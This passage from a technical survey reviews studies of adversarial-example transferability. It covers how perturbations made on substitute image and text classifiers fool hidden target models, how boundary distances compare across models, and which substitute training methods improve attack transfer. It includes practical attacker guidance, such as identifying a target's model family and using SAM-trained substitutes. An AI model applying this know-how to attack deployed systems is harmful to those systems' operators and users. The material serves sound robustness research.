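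Tramèr and colleagues built the pattern artificially and leave open whether any real dataset contains something similar. On unaltered digits, they found that most pairs of models had boundaries closer to each other than to the images. In the altered dataset, querying the target with the substitute's perturbed images would expose the problem, but comparing predictions on ordinary test images would not, because the central pattern is intact in all of them.

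## Do different models put the same inputs near a boundary?

Tramèr and colleagues used altered digits to show that two accurate models can have unrelated weaknesses, but whether ordinary models do has to be measured. Most experiments test whether models share directions to the boundary, because a single query shows whether a perturbation also works on the target. Measurements of the distance values come mainly from small models of handwritten digits. Evidence on whether models rank inputs by distance in the same order is the thinnest and mostly indirect, although a privacy auditor relies on that ranking.

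### Average gaps between boundaries

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues measured directional distances for logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected neural network. They trained all three on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on DREBIN, a collection of Android programs that the models classify as malware or harmless. From each test input, they moved in steps of L2 length 0.05 until the prediction changed, then compared where the models' boundaries lay along the same line.

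The boundary was closest in the direction of an adversarial example and furthest in the direction of a random input. For most pairs of models and most directions, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to the substitute's boundary. For digits, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from logistic regression's. The pattern was the same on DREBIN and with the L1 norm. The DREBIN distances are harder to interpret because a program either has a feature or lacks it, but the search used fractional values, since whole steps would have been too coarse.

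The support vector machine was an exception. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when it was the substitute. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to their implementation, which separates each class from all the others and so leads to a different search for adversarial examples.

The most detailed figures are for pairs of neural networks on digits, measured in the adversarial direction. The substitute's boundary was 1.64 from the input on average, and the mean gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32, or 20% of that distance. When the target had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs), the mean gap rose to 0.63, or 38%.

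Two means cannot differ by more than the mean absolute difference, so the figures also put the average transfer distance between 1.32 and 1.96 for the ordinary target and between 1.01 and 2.27 for the adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues used perturbations of size 5, so it is not surprising that many of them fooled both targets. This is good evidence for the direction claim when perturbations are large. It is only partial evidence for the value claim, because both distances are measured along a direction chosen on the substitute, and the target's boundary may be closer in another direction.

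An attacker doesn't need the substitute's exact direction either. A direction with alignment $A$ reaches a flat boundary at distance $D$ after $D/A$, so a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is long enough if $A\ge D/\varepsilon$. The squared alignments of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the number of such directions that can work is at most

$$k=\left\lfloor\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{D}\right)^2\right\rfloor,$$

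provided the image has at least that many pixels. With $D=1$ and $\varepsilon=5$, there are 25.

Tramèr and colleagues searched for perpendicular directions of this kind on real networks, again with perturbations of size 5. Between two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the substitute, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the substitute 99% of the time and the target 89%. Even on digits, the more complex convolutional networks shared fewer directions. An average of 15.18 fooled the substitute, of which 2.24 also fooled the target, and random mixtures fooled the substitute 80% of the time and the target 63%.

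### What an average conceals

With a mean gap of 0.32, the estimate for a single image could be anywhere from nearly exact to badly wrong. Up to about a fifth of the images could have a gap as large as the average distance, 1.64, if the remaining gaps were tiny.

Suppose a substitute's distances for five images average 1.64. The table gives three possible sets of target distances along the same directions, each with a mean gap of 0.32. The last row is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both models' distances rank the images in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

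| Image | Substitute | Target with a constant error | Target with one large error | Target with scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 2.80 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.12 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.52 | 2.20 | 1.70 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |

A few queries to the target could easily correct a constant error, but the scattered errors make the ranking misleading. To judge an estimate for one input, we therefore need the error for each image, or at least the spread of the errors. We also need results from models and images closer to those in use, since a digit image has 784 pixel values and a photograph typically has more than a hundred thousand.

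### Attackable and robust inputs

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) examines a coarse version of the ranking claim, that known models can be used to identify which inputs lie close to an unknown model's boundary. It defines an input's attackability on a model as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, which is the input's boundary distance.

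Their images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. For each image, they took the sign of the loss gradient and looked for the smallest L-infinity step in that direction that changed the prediction. They called an image attackable if the step was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39. Three networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) were available for training, and a wide ResNet served as the unseen target.

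For each known network, Raina and Gales trained a small detector that takes the network's internal representation of an image and outputs the probability that the image is attackable. They averaged the three probabilities to make a prediction for the target. They also trained a second set of detectors for robust images. For comparison, they tried prediction confidence, on the theory that images classified with low confidence lie near a boundary. They tested both the known networks' average confidence and the target's own.

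A companion paper, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), repeats the experiment with text. The data were film reviews labelled positive or negative and Twitter messages labelled with one of six emotions. The known models were BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, and the target was ELECTRA. All four are language models of similar size. Because text has no pixels, Raina and Gales measured the size of a perturbation by how far word substitutions moved a numerical representation of the text's meaning. The thresholds were 0.15 and 0.35.

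They scored each detector by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that deserve the label) and recall (the share of deserving inputs that the detector flags). These are the scores on the unseen targets:

| Inputs to find | Detector | Known models' confidence | Target's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
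| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.435 | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.385 | 0.161 | 0.134 |
| Attackable, film reviews | 0.461 | 0.243 | 0.244 |
| Attackable, Twitter | 0.516 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| Robust, film reviews | 0.476 | 0.449 | 0.448 |
| Robust, Twitter | 0.220 | 0.102 | 0.099 |

On CIFAR-100, detectors that had never seen the target model identified its robust images far better than the target's own confidence did. On this dataset, an image's distance from the boundary evidently carries over in part between architectures, and confidence is a poor substitute for it. On CIFAR-10, the detectors had no such advantage over confidence.

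F1 scores from different rows are not comparable, as Raina and Gales point out, because F1 depends on how common the label is. If a share $p$ of the inputs is attackable, labelling every input attackable gives a precision of $p$, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$. With 52% attackable, that score is about 0.68.

The same formula does give some information about agreement between models. Raina and Gales report the best score over all cut-offs, which cannot be lower than the score from giving every image the label. A very low best score therefore means the label is rare. For CIFAR-10 images that were attackable on the wide ResNet but on none of the three known networks, the detector scored 0.006, so such images made up at most about 0.3% of the test set. On CIFAR-100 the limit is about 0.9%. If half the images were attackable on each network and the four networks were unrelated, about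 6% of images would be attackable on the wide ResNet alone.

This suggests that images near the target's boundary are usually near some other network's boundary too. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the share would also be small if the known networks had many more attackable images than the target. For robust images, the corresponding limit on CIFAR-10 is about 15%, so the networks could disagree much more. At most 1.5% of CIFAR-10 test images were robust on all four networks.

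Some evidence suggests that the ranking also helps in practice. Raina and Gales used their detector to choose which CIFAR-10 images to perturb for adversarial training of the wide ResNet. This made the network more robust than choosing the same number of images at random or by the target's uncertainty, and perturbing only 40% of the images gave competitive results.

### Agreement between attack methods

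Raina and Gales report high rank correlations of perturbation size for images, but each correlation compares two searches on the same model. They ranked images on each of the three known networks by the one-step search and by each of five other methods, including Carlini and Wagner's, and the correlations lay between 0.82 and 0.95. A search that needs little compute therefore orders a network's images much as one that needs more does, which is useful to anyone measuring distances on a substitute. These results don't show whether a different network would give the same order, and neither paper reports a rank correlation between models.

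For text, distance estimates also depend on the search method. Raina and Gales compared two attacks, TextFooler and BAE, on the same models and found correlations of 0.03 to 0.17 between their distance estimates. Each attack permits different word substitutions, so the shortest change available to one may be unavailable to the other. Attacks also succeeded on different inputs. Four attacks each fooled ELECTRA on 61% to 76% of the reviews it had classified correctly, but at least one of the four succeeded on 97%.

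A detector trained on distances from TextFooler was no better than confidence at finding the inputs that BAE could attack easily. On film reviews, the detector and both confidence measures scored 0.555, the same as labelling every review attackable if 38% of them were. A text's boundary distance therefore depends on the permitted edits as much as an image's depends on the norm, so testing whether models agree requires fixing those edits first.

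### Smallest perturbations on eight networks

*Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) tested whether a perturbation just large enough to fool one network also fools another. It used eight ImageNet networks: AlexNet, two VGGs, two versions of GoogLeNet and three ResNets. The researchers chose 10,000 photographs from the training set that all eight networks classified correctly. For each photograph and network, they altered the photograph along one of three gradient-based directions until the network's prediction changed, then tested the altered photograph on the other seven networks.

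Few of the perturbations carried over. With directions taken from the signs of the gradient, these were the rates between related networks:

| From | To | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 29.00% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 27.59% |
| GoogLeNet (Berkeley) | GoogLeNet (Princeton) | 14.23% |
| GoogLeNet (Princeton) | GoogLeNet (Berkeley) | 12.88% |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 12.13% |
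| ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | 7.97% |

Perturbations made on AlexNet almost never fooled another network. Perturbations that followed the gradient's actual values fooled other networks less often than those that used only its signs, and their best pairing, from ResNet-152 to AlexNet, succeeded only 9.99% of the time. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that using only the signs changes unimportant pixels more than necessary, and that these extra changes help fool other networks.

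These rates are much lower than the 60% to 97% reported by other studies, which used larger perturbations. A perturbation that ends just past the substitute's boundary fools the target only if the target's boundary is no further away in that direction. For 71% of the photographs, VGG-19's boundary was further away than VGG-16's in the direction chosen using VGG-16, but the result doesn't show whether it was 1% further or ten times as far. The experiment therefore shows that the substitute's distance is usually too short to fool the target, but not that the direction is bad.

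Rozsa and colleagues also illustrate how far the value can vary. They give the perturbation sizes for one photograph of a tiger shark on four networks, which are as follows after converting them to a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

| Network | L2 size |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.06 |
| GoogLeNet (Berkeley) | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.65 |

The largest estimated distance for this photograph is more than ten times the smallest. This is only one photograph, and each estimate is only an upper bound because it comes from a single gradient-based direction. But across all 10,000 photographs, the more accurate networks also tended to need larger perturbations. A substitute less accurate than the target may therefore give distances that are systematically too small.

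They assume that the ResNets' perturbations transferred more often because they were larger. In a later test on CIFAR-10, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent link between a substitute's robustness and how well its perturbations transfer. It ranked 68 networks with defences against attack, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of these ten to attack all the other networks with nine methods. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten substitutes, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, so the test is stronger evidence against a strong effect than against a moderate one.

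*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) proposes judging transfer by the size of the perturbation instead of by success rate alone. By this measure, an attacker who picks a substitute at random can do far worse than one who attacks the target directly with queries.

### Predicting whether one perturbation will transfer

An average transfer rate is of little use to an attacker who has only one attempt. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) gives the example of someone who disguises their face to pass an airport's recognition system and would not accept a 20% chance of failure. The paper tests whether such an attacker could know in advance that a particular perturbation will work.

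They strongly favored the attacker by giving the substitute and 100 targets the same architecture, training data and training algorithm, so that only their random initial weights differed. For each test image, they used a version of HopSkipJump to produce 100 different perturbations, all ending very close to the substitute's boundary, and counted how many of the 100 targets each perturbation fooled. They tested VGG-19 networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and smaller convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images. In a further test, they replaced the MNIST targets with random forests.

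| Targets | Mean share of targets fooled | Standard deviation over all perturbations | Mean standard deviation within one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional networks | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, random forests | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Whether a perturbation fooled the target depended much more on the image than on which of the image's perturbations was used. A perturbation that stops at the substitute's boundary fools the target if the target's boundary is closer in that direction. A high success rate for an image may therefore mean only that the substitute overstates the image's distance from the boundary, not that the image lies near every network's boundary.

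Katzir and Elovici then trained a second CIFAR-10 substitute with different initial weights and repeated the attack with identical settings. Matching perturbations from the two substitutes had the same outcome 80% of the time, compared with the 54% expected if the outcomes were unrelated and each perturbation succeeded 36% of the time, as before. Agreement fell to 27% after excluding perturbations that fooled no target. It was bound to fall, because the exclusion removes only cases in which the substitutes agreed, but the 27% still shows that a substitute's random seed strongly influences which targets its perturbations fool.

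Agreement across model families was weak. The share of convolutional networks that a perturbation fooled had a correlation of 0.24 with the share of random forests it fooled. This may be partly because most perturbations fooled almost none of the networks, so that share varied little.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given perturbation will fool an unknown target. Later work, including *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), still cites this conclusion. Katzir and Elovici's own CIFAR-10 figures suggest it is too strong when the attacker knows the architecture and data. The perturbations succeeded 36% of the time, so the variance in outcomes is $0.36\times0.64\approx0.23$. Differences between the perturbations' success rates account for $0.45^2\approx0.20$, or nearly nine-tenths, of that variance. Most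 perturbations must therefore have fooled either nearly all of the 100 targets or nearly none.

Someone who knew a perturbation's success rate and always predicted the more likely outcome would be wrong at most about 6% of the time. They could estimate that rate by training several more copies. This reading is hard to reconcile with Katzir and Elovici's remark that perfect transfer was extremely rare, so the individual rates would need checking. This approach also doesn't help with an unfamiliar target, as the random forests show. Even a 6% risk of error may be too high at an airport.

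Elovici later worked on a partial form of prediction. *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) orders perturbations by their estimated chance of success, so that an attacker can try the most promising one first. These probabilities are more useful to someone who wants distances for thousands of images and can tolerate occasional errors than to an attacker who needs certainty.

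### Weak points peculiar to one network

The random seed also matters in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two kinds of perturbation. Some exploit patterns in the data, which any network trained on those data is likely to learn. Others, called adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots of a single network.

To tell them apart, Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and four copies with different seeds. They attacked the original with a 100-step gradient method that aims for a chosen wrong class under an L-infinity limit. Then they averaged the four copies' output probabilities and measured how much the perturbation changed this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance $JS$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing $\tilde f$ for the averaged output, $x$ for the original image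 and $x'$ for the perturbed one, the score is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}.$$

The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between the outputs for unperturbed images of the two classes involved. A score near 0 means that the copies barely react, and a score of 1 that their outputs change as much as between two real images of those classes. The three score columns count only perturbations that fooled the original network:

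| L-infinity limit | Score below 0.10 | Score below 0.05 | Score below 0.01 | Original network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 51.4% | 23.1% | 66.5% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 32.3% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 10.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The images in the top row are the closest to the original network's boundary, at most 1/255 away. For about half of them, the perturbation that crossed that boundary changed the copies' output by less than a twentieth as much as a real change of class would. At 8/255, almost every perturbation affected the copies too. Direction therefore carries over well for large perturbations but poorly for the smallest ones, which define boundary distance. A substitute could overestimate the distance if only the target is sensitive to some small perturbation, or underestimate it if only the substitute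 is.

That doesn't settle the ranking, because a perturbation of an image may leave a copy's prediction unchanged while the copy's own boundary is 1/255 away in another direction. Crawford and colleagues' score also relies on the assumption that networks trained with different seeds learn very similar boundaries. Jagielski and colleagues' retrained models disagreed on about a third of adversarial examples, which suggests that the assumption is less safe close to the boundary.

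Crawford and colleagues found that perturbations that exploit a network's blind spots usually stop working when the image is randomly transformed. They made one set of perturbations in the ordinary way and another that fooled the original network but left the copies' predictions unchanged, then applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in training. The ordinary perturbations kept the intended wrong class 95.1% of the time. Only 3.9% of the others did, and 85.7% reverted to the original class. Testing the substitute with such changes could therefore flag distances that depend on one of its own blind spots, without training any copies. The check works only if training included these changes, and it depends on how strong they are.

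They also measured something close to a transfer distance. They ran the FMN search with gradients from the four copies but judged success on the original network. These are the mean L2 sizes, with standard deviations, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs on which they used ResNet-18:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 ± 0.21 | 0.65 ± 0.44 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 ± 0.81 | 1.03 ± 0.64 |

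The standard deviation is at least half the mean in every case, so the average would often be off by half or more for a particular image. In L-infinity, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's distance to the boundary averaged 0.013, or a little over 3/255, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

Comparisons on newer architectures count successful attacks instead of measuring distances. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for judging perturbed images with human raters, tested each image on four further ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. The number of classifiers an image fooled correlated only weakly with how noticeable people found the change, and the sign of the correlation varied between attacks. A barely visible change was therefore about as likely to fool another classifier as an obvious one. The attacks were not limited to small pixel changes,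 so this result doesn't bear on boundary distance in a fixed norm.

A simple, direct test of the ranking claim would measure every image's boundary distance on each of Crawford and colleagues' five networks, using the same search and norm, and compute the rank correlation for each pair of networks. Adding a vision transformer would show how much of the agreement remains when the architecture changes.

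## The effect of architecture and training method

A hidden target may differ from the substitute in its architecture, random seed, training data or training method. For perturbations well above the boundary distance, a different seed affects transfer least, while a different architecture or training method can stop most of the perturbations from transferring. Training the substitute with certain methods improves transfer, but can also move its boundary further from its inputs, which makes its distances a worse estimate for an ordinary target.

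### A similarity score for 69 architectures

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers by how well attacks transfer between them. For two networks $A$ and $B$, they take the set $X_{AB}$ of images that both classify correctly. They perturb each image $x$ once to fool $A$, which gives $x_A$, and once to fool $B$, which gives $x_B$, and test each perturbed image on the other network. With $y$ for the correct class and $\mathbb I$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the transfer percentage is

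$$P=\frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbb I[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb I[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big).$$

The similarity score is the natural logarithm of the transfer percentage $P$, with a small floor in case nothing transfers. Two identical networks score $\ln 100\approx4.61$ if the attack always works. A $P$ of 50 gives a score of 3.91, and a $P$ of 10 gives 2.30.

The networks came from a public library and had accuracies between 79% and 83%, a range narrow enough to keep differences in accuracy from dominating the comparison. The attack was a 50-step gradient method with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, run on 5,000 images. A stronger combination of attacks gave almost the same scores on a sample of eight networks (correlation 0.98).

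Hwang and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture to see how much of the variation comes from architecture. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels. The percentages below are geometric means because they were converted back from average log scores.

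| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimisation settings, such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime, such as augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures, the average score was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training, but the gap is smaller than it looks because the 69 networks also differ in seed, optimisation settings and, to some extent, training regime. For ResNet-50, changing the regime alone lowers the score by 0.96 compared with changing only the seed, and moving to different architectures lowers it by another 0.54. Someone who guesses the target's architecture correctly may therefore lose much of the benefit by training the substitute very differently.

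The seed matters more for smaller perturbations. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, these often hardly affected copies trained with other seeds. Hwang and colleagues' score uses a limit of 8/255, so it cannot detect such differences.

An earlier score by Somepalli and colleagues (2022) compares two networks' predictions at points on a plane through three random images, without using attacks. According to Hwang and colleagues, this work showed that the decision boundary of a single architecture can change with its initial weights. The score is noisy on ImageNet, which has too many combinations of three classes to cover. With about the same amount of computation, its results for one pair of networks had a standard deviation of 1.54 percentage points across repeated samples, compared with 0.77 for the transfer percentage. Two networks could also agree on most of the plane but have very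 different boundary distances at the three images, because most of the plane is far from all three.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

To find out which design features matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, such as its activation function and input resolution. They trained a regression model to predict the similarity of two networks from the components in which they differ, then shuffled one component at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer, called the stem, mattered about as much as the choice of normalisation or activation function. Depthwise convolution, which needs less computation than standard convolution, had little effect.

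They also sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity. The ResNets and their close relatives formed one group, and vision transformers with patches of 16 by 16 pixels formed most of another. But the groups do not simply separate convolutional networks from transformers:

- ConvNeXt-T, which is convolutional, fell into the same group as the transformer Swin-T. Both have a stem that cuts the image into 4-by-4 patches, and both use the same normalisation and activation function.
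- ViT-B with 32-by-32 patches fell into a group of mostly convolutional networks, apart from ViT-S with 16-by-16 patches.

Knowing only that the target is a transformer is therefore not enough to choose a good substitute. A model that shares the target's stem and other components may be closer to it than another transformer is.

Earlier work suggests that vision transformers and convolutional networks differ because attention tends to smooth out fine detail while convolution emphasises it, which may make them sensitive to different patterns of pixel changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, suggest instead that perturbations from vision transformers may transfer poorly because of how these networks are usually trained. Hwang and colleagues' comparison across architectures cannot separate the two explanations.

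### Families of networks

The score also averages the two directions of transfer, which can differ greatly. If 60% of the perturbations made on $A$ fool $B$ and only 10% of those made on $B$ fool $A$, the pair scores the same as one with 35% both ways. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported each direction separately for the 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks from seven families. Perturbations made on VGG-16 usually fooled Inception-v2, but the reverse was much less common. The two VGG networks were the best substitutes overall, possibly because later networks build on their plain convolutional design.

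Within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families, almost all perturbations transferred between networks of different depths, but transfer to other families was often much worse. Su and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to identify a hidden target's family by perturbing images on one network from each family and checking which network's images fool the target most often. This takes only a few queries per family, and the result could guide the choice of substitute.

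The near-perfect transfer rates within families are for an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, far above these networks' boundary distances. Su and colleagues also found that the attacks with the smallest perturbations transferred worst. Carlini and Wagner's search, which comes closest to measuring the L2 boundary distance, ranked last of the four attacks. If two networks belong to the same family, that is therefore good evidence that they share a direction, but weaker evidence that their boundary distances match.

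The distances themselves varied with accuracy. Su and colleagues measured how far images had to move before a network assigned them to a randomly chosen wrong class. For the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and distance, they fitted the mean L-infinity distance as

$$d_\infty\approx0.062+0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}).$$

This gives 0.038 for AlexNet, which has an accuracy of 56.9%, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has an accuracy of 82.7%. By this estimate, a substitute as inaccurate as AlexNet would overstate NASNet's distances more than threefold.

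Rozsa and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more accurate networks tended to need larger perturbations. The search method may explain the disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues followed a single gradient-based direction for each image, whereas Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient repeatedly, which can find much shorter perturbations on some networks. The two studies also used different networks and measured distances to different classes. Until someone resolves the disagreement, correcting a substitute's distances using accuracy alone would be unsafe.

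### Do robust networks become alike?

In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that adversarial training makes networks learn similar representations, whatever their architecture or random seed. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before its final classification layer. Their evidence came from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. If the networks also made similar predictions, one robust substitute could stand in for any robust target trained for the same task.

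Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, studied a related question, whether two networks ignore the same changes to an image. They started from random pixels and adjusted them until the first network's representation closely matched its representation of a real image. They then compared the second network's representations of the real and constructed images. A score of 1 means the second network does not distinguish the two images either. In a harsher version, they also adjusted the pixels to make the second network's two representations as different as possible.

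These are the scores for pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Each range covers both choices of first network.

| Training of the two networks | Standard search | Harsher search |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Both adversarial | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| One of each | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.07 |

The middle column supports Jones and colleagues' idea. The last column is a reason for caution, because even two robust networks respond very differently to some changes. Boundary distance depends on the single most damaging direction, so similar responses to typical changes may be of little help if the responses to the worst changes differ. The test is only indirect evidence about boundary distance, since the constructed images can be very far from the originals.

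In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the proposal that networks' representations become more similar as robustness increases. They compared networks trained to resist the same L2 perturbation size, from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, representations became more similar with robustness by all four measures. On the other two datasets, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend for ordinary images.

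The more robust the networks were, the less often their predictions agreed on ordinary images, and differences in accuracy were too small to explain the disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues traced it to the final layer, which turns the representation into a class. When they replaced the final layers of robust ImageNet networks and trained the new ones the same way, agreement rose above that of ordinary networks, except for pairs involving ResNet-18.

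The final layer determines where a network's boundary lies within its representation space, so two networks with nearly identical representations can still have different boundary distances. Retraining can't solve this problem for a hidden target because its final layer is inaccessible. The experiments don't show whether robust networks agree more on boundary distances than ordinary networks do, and the falling agreement on unperturbed images makes this unsafe to assume.

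The evidence from attack transfer is also inconclusive. Hwang and colleagues compared five ResNet-18s adversarially trained in different ways on CIFAR-10 and found an average transfer score of 3.15, or about 23%. But such networks resist many perturbations of 8/255 even when the attacker knows their weights. If direct attacks fool a network on only 40% of images, attacks transferred from another network cannot exceed 40%, however similar the two networks are. The low score may therefore be partly due to boundaries being far from the images, as well as to differences between the networks' boundaries.

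### Why a mildly robust substitute transfers better

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on a substitute trained against very small perturbations fooled ordinary targets more often than those made on an ordinary substitute. The success rate fell again when the substitute was trained against larger perturbations.

They explain this by two properties that adversarial training pushes in opposite directions. One is gradient alignment with the target. The other is smoothness, or how little the substitute's loss gradient changes as the input moves. They measure it by the largest eigenvalue $\sigma$ of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, where a smaller $\sigma$ means a smoother network. At an image where the loss is at a local minimum, the largest increase in loss that a perturbation of L2 size $\varepsilon$ can cause is roughly

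$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Adversarial training penalises this increase, so it reduces $\sigma$. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.5$, reducing $\sigma$ from 8 to 2 lowers the increase from 1 to 0.25.

Smoothness helps because an attack usually takes many steps, and on a smooth substitute those steps point in a more consistent direction. If the substitute is rough, the gradient can turn sharply between steps, and the search may follow bends that don't exist in the target.

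Adversarial training also reduces gradient alignment. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because the perturbed training images lie outside the range of natural images, so the substitute learns from different data than the target did. In their measurements, mild adversarial training made the substitute much smoother and reduced alignment only gradually. Stronger training added little smoothness, but alignment kept falling.

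This qualifies two earlier results. Demontis and colleagues found that smoother substitutes transferred better, but strong adversarial training produces very smooth substitutes that transfer worse. The ordinary substitute also seems better under the estimate $D(T,x)/A$ for the transfer distance, because its gradient at the original image is better aligned with the target's. But that estimate assumes a straight path along the first gradient. After a search of many steps, the transfer distance depends on the angle between the finished perturbation and the target's gradient, which smoothness can improve even if the starting gradient is slightly less well aligned.

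Experiments with data augmentation, which alters the training images to improve accuracy, support the explanation based on training data. Zhang and colleagues tested CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and three other common techniques. All four reduced gradient alignment and generally made transfer worse, especially with stronger augmentation. The most accurate public network may therefore be a poor substitute, because its accuracy may be due to such techniques.

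### Flat minima

Zhang and colleagues then looked for training methods that improve smoothness without losing as much alignment. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved alignment most. It trains the network towards a flat minimum, a set of weights at which the training loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly. Input Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels, improved smoothness more than SAM did, and the two can be combined.

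The table shows how often CIFAR-10 perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 fooled four ordinary targets. The figures are percentages, averaged over three seeds of the substitute.

| Substitute's training | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3 | 42.3 | 53.6 | 70.7 |
| Strongest CutMix | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 15.1 |
| Mild adversarial | 59.0 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 65.3 |
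| SAM | 76.1 | 64.3 | 74.5 | 88.5 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 83.1 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 91.5 |

These results are more relevant to boundary distance than most transfer rates, because the perturbation limit of 4/255 (about 0.016) is only a little above the average boundary distance of 0.013 that Crawford and colleagues measured for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At this limit, mild adversarial training was better than ordinary training against two targets, made no real difference against a third and was worse against DenseNet-121. At a limit of 8/255, it was clearly better against the first three and about equal against DenseNet-121. The advantage of a mildly robust substitute is therefore less certain for short perturbations than for long ones. SAM helped in every column.

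On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the best training method depended on the target model. At 8/255, attacks from ordinary substitutes fooled VGG-16 on 28.7% of images and MobileNetV2 on 18.3%. Mild adversarial training raised these rates to 52.1% and 59.3%, while SAM raised them to 58.7% and 42.3%. SAM combined with Jacobian regularisation was best against VGG-16, at 76.6%, and reached 73.1% against MobileNetV2. SAM combined with a penalty on the loss gradient did better against MobileNetV2, at 78.5%.

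### Diverse ensembles

An attacker can also use several substitutes at once. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that combines this idea with a kind of flatness measured by changing the input while the weights stay fixed. A perturbed image is in a flat region if the attack still works when the image changes slightly.

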